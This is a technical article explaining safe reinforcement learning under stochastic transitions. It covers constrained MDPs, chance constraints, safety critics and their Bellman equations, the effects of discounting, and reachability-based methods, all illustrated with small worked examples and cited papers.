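# Safe reinforcement learning under stochastic dynamics: estimating and limiting the probability of constraint violation

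## Random outcomes, safety costs and constrained decision processes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain outcomes, such as a robot arm tipping over a carton or a drone hitting a wall. Often the agent cannot rule out such an outcome, because the same action in the same situation sometimes ends well and sometimes badly. A designer can then try to estimate the probability of the bad outcome and keep it below a limit. The methods come partly from machine learning and partly from operations research, where researchers have studied controlled random systems since the middle of the twentieth century.

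### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, trace to work in the 1940s and early 1950s by Richard Bellman, Lloyd Shapley and others. An MDP has four parts. A state $s$ describes the situation at one step, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number the agent receives for the step.

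Transitions are stochastic if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, each with its own probability, and deterministic if it always leads to the same next state. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. This choice can also be random, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ denotes the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

In a small example, an agent starts in state S and has two actions. "Short" earns 10 and leads to an edge state E, while "Long" earns 6 and leads safely to the goal G. From E the agent has only one action, which leads to G with probability 0.9 and to F with probability 0.1. The designer has defined entering F as a constraint violation. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends at G or F, and neither adds any reward.

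Two paths start with the action "short", S–E–G with probability 1 × 0.9 and S–E–F with probability 1 × 0.1. Only the second contains a violation, so the violation probability of "short" is 0.1. For "long" it is 0.

The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ that shrinks later rewards. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

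$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

No reward follows E, so $V(E)=0$. If the policy chooses "short" with probability $p$, then $V(S) = 10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$, which is largest at $p = 1$. The short route gives a reward of 10 whether or not the agent falls, so an agent that maximises return alone always takes it and falls in one run out of ten.

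The equation needs the transition probabilities, and a learning agent usually lacks them. It has only the transitions it has been through. A temporal-difference update replaces the average over next states with the one next state that actually occurred:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that reaching G paid 20. The true value of E would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, yet no single trip from E ever yields 18: nine in ten yield 20 and the rest yield 0. Each update pulls the estimate a little towards one of those two numbers, and over many trips it settles around 18, because the pulls occur in proportion to the probabilities. Under stochastic transitions a single sample is therefore a noisy target, and it is the averaging that recovers the right answer. The same scheme can train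 a safety critic, a learned estimate of violation probability.

### Putting a limit on cost

Subtracting a penalty $w$ from the reward at F can stop the agent falling. "Short" is then worth $10 - 0.1w$, so "long" becomes the better route once $w$ exceeds 40. This threshold depends on the chance of falling. If that chance were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 80. A designer who knows how much risk is acceptable but doesn't know the transition probabilities therefore has no direct way to choose $w$.

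A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer state the limit itself. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, which may differ from the one for rewards. The usual reference for the model is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others, with objectives such as delay, loss and throughput. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning later adopted the framework. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) credits Altman with it and lists more than twenty algorithms built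 on the expected-cost version.

In the two-route example, let the cost be 1 on entering F and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and let $d = 0.05$. The expected cost is $0.1p$, so $p$ can be at most one half. The best policy chooses between the routes with a fair coin and has an expected return of 8. The best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint always takes "long" and has a return of 6. Without the constraint, randomising would not improve on the best deterministic policy.

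Before the coin toss, the policy has a 0.05 probability of violating the constraint, but if the coin comes up "short", that probability rises to 0.1. A policy can therefore satisfy a limit of 0.05 even if, half the time, it takes an action with twice that risk.

Randomised policies also make the problem tractable. Classical dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation backwards from the end, applies to a single objective, and Feinberg and Shwartz note that it usually cannot directly solve problems with constraints on further criteria. Linear programming can solve them because the expected cost is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and action. With known transitions, the whole CMDP becomes a linear program (Lu and Yi, 2026, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*). Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard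 even with a single constraint (McMahan, 2025, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*), so no fast exact algorithm exists unless P = NP.

### Three different limits

"The agent must be safe" can mean at least three things: the average cumulative cost stays low, the probability of any violation stays low, or no violation ever occurs. In the lay summary of McMahan's paper, a self-driving car faces all three requirements: a limit on its average carbon dioxide output, a limit on the chance of excessive wear, and a fuel constraint that must hold at every moment of the trip. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, lists the same three aims and adds conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes.

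The three quantities differ if F is instead a ditch where the agent spends three steps, each with a cost of 1, before the episode ends. A fall then costs 3, so the expected cost of "short" is 0.3, but its violation probability is still 0.1.

| Limit | Condition | Largest share of "short" | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative cost at most 0.05 | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t c_t] \le 0.05$ | 1/6 | 6.67 |
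| Probability of any violation at most 0.05 | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{agent enters F}) \le 0.05$ | 1/2 | 8 |
| No violation at all | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{agent enters F}) = 0$ | 0 | 6 |

The second row is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of a bad event. In this table the average-cost limit is stricter than the chance constraint, and when the cost counts steps in unsafe states it can never be looser. Wachi and colleagues give the short proof. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality), and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

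$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}\big) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe}\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big].$$

So a designer can enforce a chance constraint by bounding the expected count, but this reduces the reward, here from 8 to 6.67.

The guarantee is only useful for small limits. An agent that takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode averages one per episode, and so does an agent that takes a hundred in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest, but their violation probabilities are 1 and 0.01. Lu and Yi object to expected-cost limits because such limits may fail to control rare runs with very high cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view for robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that limiting the chance of hitting an obstacle during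 an episode is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost, though a suitable choice of cost can make the expected-cost limit imply the probability limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop collecting either. If its expected damage may be at most $c$, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. With $c = 5$, this probability is 5/6, so one run in six ends with no damage, about a third end with more than 5, and about 13 per cent with more than 10. If the limit of 5 must instead hold with probability one, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right, so its damage is 5 in every run. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so the variation in damage under the first brings no extra reward.

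Five lefts and then a right also satisfies the expected-damage limit, but that limit gives no reason to prefer it, and the agent has to remember how much damage it has already taken. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this memory matters in general. They study a strict form of the third limit, in which the running total of cost may never exceed the budget at any step. Policies that ignore the total so far can be arbitrarily bad under this limit, and policies that are optimal under an average or a chance limit can exceed it by any amount. Their example is a car's fuel tank, with refuelling as a negative cost. A car that starts with 40 litres and must burn 50 before reaching a pump can be within budget by the end of the trip, even though it would run out of fuel before reaching the pump.

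The first two limits coincide in one common set-up, where the cost is 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, the episode ends at the first violation, and there is no discount. The total cost of a run is then 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability of a violation. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) defines its safety constraint this way, and the original two-route example has the same form. The limits also coincide when the episode continues after a violation, provided the state records that a violation has occurred and only the first one has a cost.

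A limit on the probability of ever entering a marked state can be written as an expected-cost limit, so ordinary CMDP methods apply. This makes it much easier to handle than the chance constraints that have a reputation for being intractable. McMahan writes that for more than a decade nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for chance constraints, even an approximate one. That difficulty concerns constraints on a cumulative cost with an arbitrary budget, such as "the chance of more than 40 units of wear is at most 0.05".

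If costs are never negative and every violation has a positive cost, all three requirements are equivalent at a limit of exactly zero, because a nonnegative quantity with mean zero is zero with probability one. The requirements therefore differ only in how they treat risk that the designer has decided to accept.

### Randomness and ignorance

Everything so far took the probability of 0.1 as given. In practice the agent does not know it, so its next trip from E is uncertain for two reasons. The edge gives way at random one time in ten, and would do so even if the agent knew the probability. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The agent has also seen only a limited number of trips, so it can only estimate the probability, which is epistemic uncertainty.

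More data reduces the agent's uncertainty about the probability of falling but doesn't make the outcome of each trip less random. After ten trips from E, there is a 35 per cent chance ($0.9^{10}$) that the agent has never fallen, in which case the observed frequency of falls is 0. After a thousand trips, its estimate will probably lie between 0.08 and 0.12, but the probability of falling on the next trip is still 0.1.

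The two also behave differently over repeated runs. Suppose a bridge either always holds or always collapses, and an agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to collapse. For a single crossing, the agent's estimated probability of falling is the same as at the edge at E. Over a hundred crossings, with the bridge rebuilt identically each time, the agent at the bridge falls either never or every time, while the agent at E falls about ten times. One careful test is enough to show whether the bridge holds, but no amount of testing lowers the risk of falling at E.

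Methods with formal guarantees have to distinguish risk inherent in the dynamics from uncertainty due to limited data, and Lu and Yi do so explicitly. When the transition probabilities are known, they compute the violation probability exactly. When the probabilities are unknown, the agent keeps a set of transition probabilities that are plausible given its samples and computes the violation probability under the worst of them. This gives an upper bound that reflects both the inherent risk and the limited data. More sampling can lower the bound, but not below the true violation probability.

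Now suppose E always leads to G. The violation probability of "short" drops from 0.1 to 0, so all three limits allow it, and the best policy takes it every time and earns 10, whether the designer set the limit at 0.05 or 0.2. If E always led to F instead, the probability would be 1 and E would be a dead-end, a state that is not yet a violation but from which every policy ends in one. With deterministic transitions and a policy that does not randomise, the violation probability of an action is always 0 or 1, and the agent can find out which from a single trip. With stochastic transitions, the probability can also lie between 0 and 1. When E leads to G nine times in ten, the agent learns little more from a first safe trip than that a fall is not certain.

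## The Bellman equation for the probability of violation

An agent that had to avoid only the edge at E could estimate its risk by counting how often it falls. In a larger problem, a violation may lie hundreds of steps ahead and the agent may rarely visit the same state twice, so counting complete runs wastes most of its experience. The Bellman equation lets the agent learn from every step. However, the equation applies to expected sums, and it is not obvious that the probability of violation can be written as one.

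### From a sum of costs to a probability

It becomes one in the set-up where expected cost and violation probability coincide: a cost of 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, no discount, and an episode that ends at the first violation. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the first violation, with $T=\infty$ for a run without one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{P}_\pi(T<\infty).$$

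Now let $q(s,a)$ be the violation probability when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. If $s$ is itself a violation, $q(s,a)=1$ whatever happens next. Otherwise a violation occurs exactly when one occurs from the next state onwards. By the Markov property, the chance of that depends only on the next state and the action there. Averaging over everything that can come next gives a Bellman equation:

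$$q(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,q(s',a').$$

In the two-route example, $q$ is 1 at F and 0 at G. At E it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The action "short" always leads to E, so its violation probability is also 0.1. The action "long" has violation probability 0.

The safety critic in Recovery RL learns from this equation with one addition. Thananjeyan and colleagues include a risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, a factor of at most 1 that shrinks a violation for each step of delay:

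$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$ the two equations are the same.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the quantity from control theory, where reachability analysis asks whether a system can get into a given set of states. In a deterministic system under a fixed deterministic policy the answer is yes or no. For stochastic systems they replace it with a probability $\phi^\pi(s)$ and prove that

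$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\big\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Their method, RESPO, uses this function to decide how much weight each state gives to reward and how much to safety.

RESPO's formula gives the same values as Recovery RL's. At a violation, Recovery RL's equation gives 1 + 0 = 1, and RESPO's gives the maximum of 1 and some probability, which is also 1. At any other state, both give the expected value at the next state. The only other difference is that $\phi$ depends on a state and $Q$ on a state and an action, and averaging $Q$ over the policy's actions removes this difference. The maximum requires inputs between 0 and 1. If a badly trained network estimated 1.2 for the next state, RESPO's formula would return 1.2 at a violation, while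 Recovery RL's would still return 1 because of the factor $1-c$. Thananjeyan and colleagues prevent such estimates anyway by passing the critic's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into that range.

### Why one sampled next state is enough

A temporal-difference update computes the backup from a single sampled next state. This does not bias the backup in Recovery RL's equation, because the equation is linear in the next value. If the backup takes a maximum, however, averaging it over samples generally gives a different answer from taking the maximum with the average next value. Suppose the entry for the current state is 0.5 and the next state has a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The maximum of 0.5 and the average next value is 0.5, but the average of the two possible maxima, 0.5 and 1, is 0.75.

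The gap disappears when the entry for the current state can only be 0 or 1. At a violation every sample gives 1. Everywhere else every sample gives the next state's value unchanged, and these values average to the expectation. The maximum can therefore pass through the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\,\phi(s')\}\big] = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(s')\big\}.$$

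The proof by Ganai and colleagues depends on this step. It makes a target computed from a single sampled next state unbiased, or right on average, given the current estimates for the states that follow. Any error in those estimates passes into the target, and averaging doesn't remove it.

When transitions are deterministic, the order of the maximum and the expectation does not matter, because there is only one next state to average over. A graded quantity, such as how deeply the agent has entered a forbidden area, can then replace the indicator. Ganai and colleagues point out that the graded version does not directly apply to stochastic transitions.

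### When the episode goes on after a violation

The sum of costs equals a probability only if it excludes everything after the first violation. If an agent that falls at F climbs out and returns to E to try again, an ordinary cost critic, without the factor $1-c$, estimates the expected number of falls $N$. Since $N = 0.1\,(1+N)$, $N$ is 0.111, slightly more than the true probability of 0.1. If the edge gave way six times in ten, $N$ would be 1.5, which cannot be a probability and which a critic with a sigmoid output could not represent.

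Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, deal with this by changing the environment. They attach the cost, which they call damage, to a transition instead of a state: $D_{t+1}$ is 1 if the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ breaks the constraint. The agent then moves to an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where no further damage occurs. Damage can therefore occur at most once in a run. The events "damage at the first step", "damage at the second step" and so on exclude one another, and their probabilities add up to the probability of any damage. Splitting off the first term of that sum and applying the Markov property to the rest gives their Bellman theorem:

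$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{t+1} + q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big].$$

This version has no factor $1-c$ because the absorbing state already contributes 0. It is an ordinary, undiscounted Bellman equation with damage in place of reward, so standard software can learn its solution, provided the environment stops at the first violation.

Recovery RL's factor and RESPO's maximum don't need episodes to end at the first violation, because their backups ignore everything after it. In the example they give 0.1 and 0.6 even when the agent climbs out and carries on. A designer who wants a probability can therefore let training episodes continue after a violation, but then can't use an ordinary cost critic, which would estimate the expected number of violations. By Boole's inequality, that number is at least the probability of violation when there is no discount, so mistaking it for the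 probability errs towards caution.

### The equation has more than one solution

In all the calculations so far the episode ended at G, which set the risk there to 0. Suppose instead that the agent stays at G for ever, like a robot that has parked. The equation for G then reads $q(G)=q(G)$, and every number satisfies it. If $q(G)=x$, the other values follow:

$$q(S,\text{short}) = q(E) = 0.1 + 0.9x, \qquad q(S,\text{long}) = x.$$

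The correct solution has $x=0$. Setting $x=1$ gives a risk of 1 everywhere, and setting $x=0.5$ gives a risk of 0.55 for "short" and 0.5 for "long". More data cannot rule out these two incorrect solutions, because they also satisfy the equation exactly at every state.

With a discount $\gamma<1$, the equation has only one solution. Each backup shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate solutions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the backup is a contraction and repeated backups converge to the same solution from any starting values. At $\gamma=1$, a backup may leave the largest difference unchanged, as it does at G.

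Any solution of the Bellman equation with values between 0 and 1 is at least as high as the true probability of violation at every state, so the true probability is the smallest such solution, called the least fixed point. Repeated backups converge to it if they start from 0. After $n$ backups, the value of a state is the probability of a violation within $n-1$ steps, which rises towards the probability of a violation at any time as $n$ grows. Backups that start from 1 stay at 1. It is easy to set every entry of a table to 0, but a neural network starts from random weights, which with a sigmoid output often give values around 0.5. Each update at one state also changes the values at others, so the convergence guarantee for backups from 0 does not carry over to neural networks.

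Another remedy is to set the values of the terminal states by hand. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define their violation probability this way, with 1 at every failure state and 0 at every other terminal state. If the policy is certain to reach a terminal state eventually, the equation has only one solution, because two solutions can differ at a state by at most their largest difference anywhere times the chance that the run is still going after $n$ steps, and that chance shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A drone that may hover indefinitely isn't certain to reach a terminal state. Its designer would have to mark some hovering states as safe terminal states, which requires already knowing that the drone can stay in them.

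A finite horizon avoids the problem of false solutions. Let $q_n(s,a)$ be the probability of a violation within $n$ steps. Since $q_n$ depends only on $q_{n-1}$, it can be computed recursively from $q_0(s,a)=c(s)$ without solving an equation. The critic then needs the number of remaining steps as an extra input, and the probability excludes any violation after the horizon, even one step later.

### What a discount does to the estimate

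Both Recovery RL and RESPO train their critics with a discount below 1. Ganai and colleagues give convergence as the reason, and their sampled target, the maximum of the indicator and $\gamma\,p(s')$, where $p$ is the learned estimate of $\phi$, again matches Recovery RL's case by case. In both methods the discount changes what the critic estimates. A violation after $T$ steps now contributes $\gamma^T$ instead of 1, so

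$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\big], \qquad\text{with } \gamma^\infty = 0.$$

The discounted critic gives the probability of a violation in a modified episode that can end at random after any step. The episode continues after each step with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends without a violation. A violation at step $T$ then happens only if the episode continues for $T$ steps, which has probability $\gamma^T$. The episode lasts 100 steps on average if $\gamma=0.99$ and two steps if $\gamma=0.5$.

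Since $\gamma^T \le 1$, the discounted value never exceeds the true violation probability and is usually lower. In the two-route example, F is two steps from S, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the value of "short" is 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. The true risk of this action is 0.1, so a limit of 0.09 should forbid it, but the critic's value is under the limit. With a limit of 0.085, the critic's value is under the limit at S and exceeds it only at E, where it is 0.09 and the agent has no other action left.

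The discounted value also depends on when the cost is counted. If the cost is assigned to the transition from E to F, as in *Assured RL*, rather than to the state F, it is counted one step earlier, and the same discount gives 0.09 for "short" instead of 0.081. The two conventions agree without a discount, but with one, a threshold that suits one implementation may be wrong for another.

A designer can recover a valid bound for a fixed number of steps $H$. Every violation within $H$ steps contributes at least $\gamma^H$ to the average, so $Q \ge \gamma^H\,\mathbb{P}(T\le H)$, and therefore

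$$\mathbb{P}(T\le H) \;\le\; \frac{Q}{\gamma^H}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, the true probability can be up to 2.73 times the critic's value. To guarantee at most a 5 per cent chance of violation within 100 steps, the designer must keep the critic's value below about 0.018. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor for 100 steps is nearly 38,000, which makes the bound useless. The bound is exact when all violations occur at step $H$, so it cannot be improved without knowing more about when violations happen.

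Rescaling cannot fix every error, because a discount can also reverse the order of two actions. Suppose a third route from S led to a violation with probability 0.2, but only after ten steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ its value is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, lower than the 0.081 of "short", although a violation is twice as likely. No threshold on the critic can forbid the third route and still allow "short". A policy trained to minimise this critic would also prefer the third route, because its violation comes later.

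Recovery RL uses discounts far below 0.99. The table gives Thananjeyan and colleagues' settings for the version with a model-free recovery policy. The last column, calculated from these settings, shows how many steps away an inevitable violation can be and still push the critic's value over the threshold.

| Task | Risk discount | Threshold | Farthest certain violation over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
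| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Object extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Maze from images | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps |
| Obstacle avoidance on a physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

In the maze, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps has a value of 0.125, which is below the threshold of 0.15 and therefore allowed. The same is true of a collision two steps away that has an even chance of happening. The threshold therefore limits how far ahead the agent looks at least as much as it limits the probability of a collision, and 0.15 does not mean a 15 per cent chance of hitting a wall. This may be adequate for an agent that can stop or turn within a couple of steps, but it offers little protection against dead ends that begin more steps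 before the collision.

Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic for the navigation tasks at larger discount factors. Raising the factor made the estimated risk rise more gradually towards an obstacle, which gives earlier warning. When the factor was too high, the estimates began to "bleed" across the whole space, and safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Some of these high estimates may be accurate rather than a failure of learning. If a policy is certain to hit a wall eventually, wherever it starts, its undiscounted violation probability is 1 everywhere. A short look-ahead can still distinguish a state next to the wall from one in the middle of the room.

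### Risk as a yes-or-no question

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object to the discount on principle. It makes the critic less accurate, they argue, so designers have to choose conservative thresholds, and those restrict exploration. It is worst of all when the aim is to avoid failure for ever, because a set of states that is approximately safe need not be safe. They therefore keep $\gamma=1$ and accept a backup that is not a contraction. In exchange they assume deterministic transitions and a critic $b$ that can only be 0 or 1:

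$$b(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

The minimum replaces the average over the policy's actions, so $b$ describes the safest possible continuation rather than the current policy. An action has value 1 if the agent is already violating the constraint or if every action in the next state has value 1. In a dead end, all actions have value 1.

This equation also has several solutions, and Castellano and colleagues describe them all. One assigns the value 1 everywhere, which is useless. In every other solution, the states where at least one action has the value 0 form a set that the agent can stay in forever without a violation and cannot enter from outside. For example, if a building has two safe rooms with no door between them, a critic that labels one room safe and the other unsafe is a valid solution, though an over-cautious one. A critic that labels only half a room safe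 is not a solution if the agent can walk there from the other half, because the equation would give that step the value 0 and the other half would have to be labelled safe too. A solution may therefore wrongly reject safe states, but it never accepts a state from which failure is unavoidable.

For the parked robot, if E always leads to G and G leads only to itself, the binary equation has only two solutions because values are restricted to 0 and 1. Either G and both routes have the value 0, or everything outside F also has the value 1. Under stochastic transitions, the equation had one solution for every $x$ between 0 and 1, and intermediate values such as 0.55 for "short" look like reasonable estimates of risk.

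To prevent the network from outputting 1 everywhere, their algorithm starts with a set of states that the designer knows to be safe. It trains a classifier on these states and on transitions that the current network labels unsafe, recomputes the labels, and repeats until the network's outputs match its own labels on the whole data set. The known-safe states serve the same purpose as terminal values set by hand. In preliminary tests on a simulated inverted pendulum, the method did better than an established safety critic, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how it would perform on larger systems.

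Under stochastic transitions a critic with only two values can still answer a narrower question: is there any chance of a violation at all? That is the purpose of the algorithm in *Assured RL*, whose constraints must hold almost surely, meaning with probability one. It learns a barrier function $B(s,a)$, which is 0 if the violation probability is zero and $-\infty$ if it is positive. All entries start at 0, and after each step with damage $d$ the algorithm updates

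$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

A safe step adds $\log 1 = 0$, while a step with damage adds $\log 0 = -\infty$, which no later observation can undo. In the two-route example, the first fall sets the entry for E to $-\infty$. The next time the agent takes "short" and arrives at E, the entry for "short" also becomes $-\infty$, and from then on the agent takes "long". The algorithm would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling the same way, so its estimates no longer reflect the size of the risk. This information would not be lost if both the transitions and the policy were deterministic.

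The big advantage of testing for zero risk is that a single violation proves the risk is not zero. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, work out how long this takes in a simpler problem, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several machines and each machine causes damage with its own fixed probability. A machine with damage probability $\mu$ takes $1/\mu$ trials on average to cause damage, which is ten trials for a probability of 0.1 and a thousand for 0.001. The agent treats a machine as safe until it causes damage and then discards it, so it never discards a machine with zero risk.

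If the designer tolerates some damage, the rule no longer works, because even an acceptable machine fails now and then. In this case, Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test. After each trial, the test compares how likely the results so far would be for an acceptable machine and for an unacceptable one. It requires a margin between the acceptable and unacceptable levels of risk, and gives no definite result for a machine whose risk falls inside that margin. It can also discard an acceptable machine.

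Ganai and colleagues observe that in stochastic settings even the safest policy may have some chance of a violation from a large part of the state space, which makes a yes-or-no definition of safety too conservative to be practical. For example, the first two navigation tasks in Recovery RL add Gaussian noise to every movement, so a jump of any size has nonzero probability. A binary critic that applied the definition strictly would therefore label almost everything in those tasks unsafe.

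### Exact estimates that never settle

Each estimate of violation probability above is for a fixed policy. When an agent uses these estimates to change its policy, the probabilities change too. Lee and colleagues show that this process can oscillate forever, even if every estimate is exact. They want a deterministic policy, because it is easier to explain, that is optimal from every state subject to a limit on the undiscounted violation probability.

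Their example is a corridor with four positions: a failure state X, two ordinary states $s^1$ and $s^2$, and a goal G. At $s^1$ the agent chooses left, towards X, or right, towards $s^2$. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. At $s^2$ it has no choice, and it reaches G with probability 0.3 or returns to $s^1$ with probability 0.7. Every step has a reward of −1, so the agent earns most by ending the episode quickly, and going left is the quicker way to end it. The limit on the probability of reaching X is 0.85.

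The probability of failure depends on the agent's next move at $s^1$ and also on what it does there on later visits:

| Next move at $s^1$ | Left on later visits | Right on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Suppose the policy is to go right. The critic for this policy estimates that going left once gives a violation probability of 0.82, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to left for the better reward. But it now goes left on every visit, and the critic for the new policy estimates a probability of 0.89, which is over the limit. The agent switches back to right, left appears acceptable again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

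All four numbers are correct. The mistake is to treat 0.82 as the risk of always going left, when it is the risk of going left once and then always going right. If movements always succeeded, both numbers for left would be 1. A randomised policy could settle at a mixture with a risk of exactly 0.85, but Lee and colleagues have ruled out randomisation. They add that with some settings the oscillation can look like ordinary noise in learning, especially with neural networks, which few people expect to converge cleanly. This may be why earlier work on similar problems had not reported it.

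Lee and colleagues' remedy is to forbid an action permanently once it has broken the limit at any iteration. In the corridor, the policy then settles on moving right from the third iteration. In ordinary learning, however, this rule could permanently forbid good actions, because the first estimates are close to random. They therefore build up the constraints by horizon instead of by iteration. They start with the probability of failing within one step, which is stable because it doesn't depend on later decisions. At each longer horizon, an action stays available only if its estimated risk has also been within the limit at every shorter horizon. To save computation, they reuse estimates from the previous horizon, which are typically too high, so the approximation is conservative. The algorithm needs a model of the transitions, and they propose it as a starting point for a version that learns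 without one.

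## Safety rules that rely on deterministic transitions

Many safe reinforcement learning methods assume that transitions are deterministic, so they test whether a violation will occur rather than estimate its probability. These tests are correct when the assumption holds, but when transitions are stochastic, they can approve actions that lead to a violation a third of the time or more.

### The largest future margin

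Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a control theory method for finding the states from which a system can stay out of a forbidden region forever. Engineers traditionally solve the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, engineers have used this approach in practice on systems with at most six state variables. Reinforcement learning can instead approximate the solution from sampled transitions, and researchers have applied it to systems with more than a hundred.

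The designer supplies a margin function $h(s)$, which is positive at a violation and zero or negative everywhere else. If a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, $h$ could be 2 minus the distance, so the margin is −3 at 5 metres and +0.5 at 1.5 metres. The value of a state under a policy is the largest margin on the run that follows:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_t h(s_t).$$

If this value is not positive, the run contains no violation. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the constraint in a method called RCRL. Yu and colleagues prefer it to a limit on expected cumulative cost because a cumulative cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run, while a car, for example, has to keep a safe distance at every moment.

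Yu and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, which they consider reasonable for safe control. The largest margin from $s$ onwards is then either the current margin or the largest margin from the one possible next state onwards:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h^\pi(s')\}.$$

For the safest possible policy, the backup uses the action with the lowest next value:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\{h(s),\, \min_a V_h^*(s')\}.$$

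A state that is not a violation but has a positive $V_h^*$ is a dead-end. The test depends only on the sign of the value. Doubling every negative margin would not change which states pass, because a maximum selects one number rather than combining positive and negative ones.

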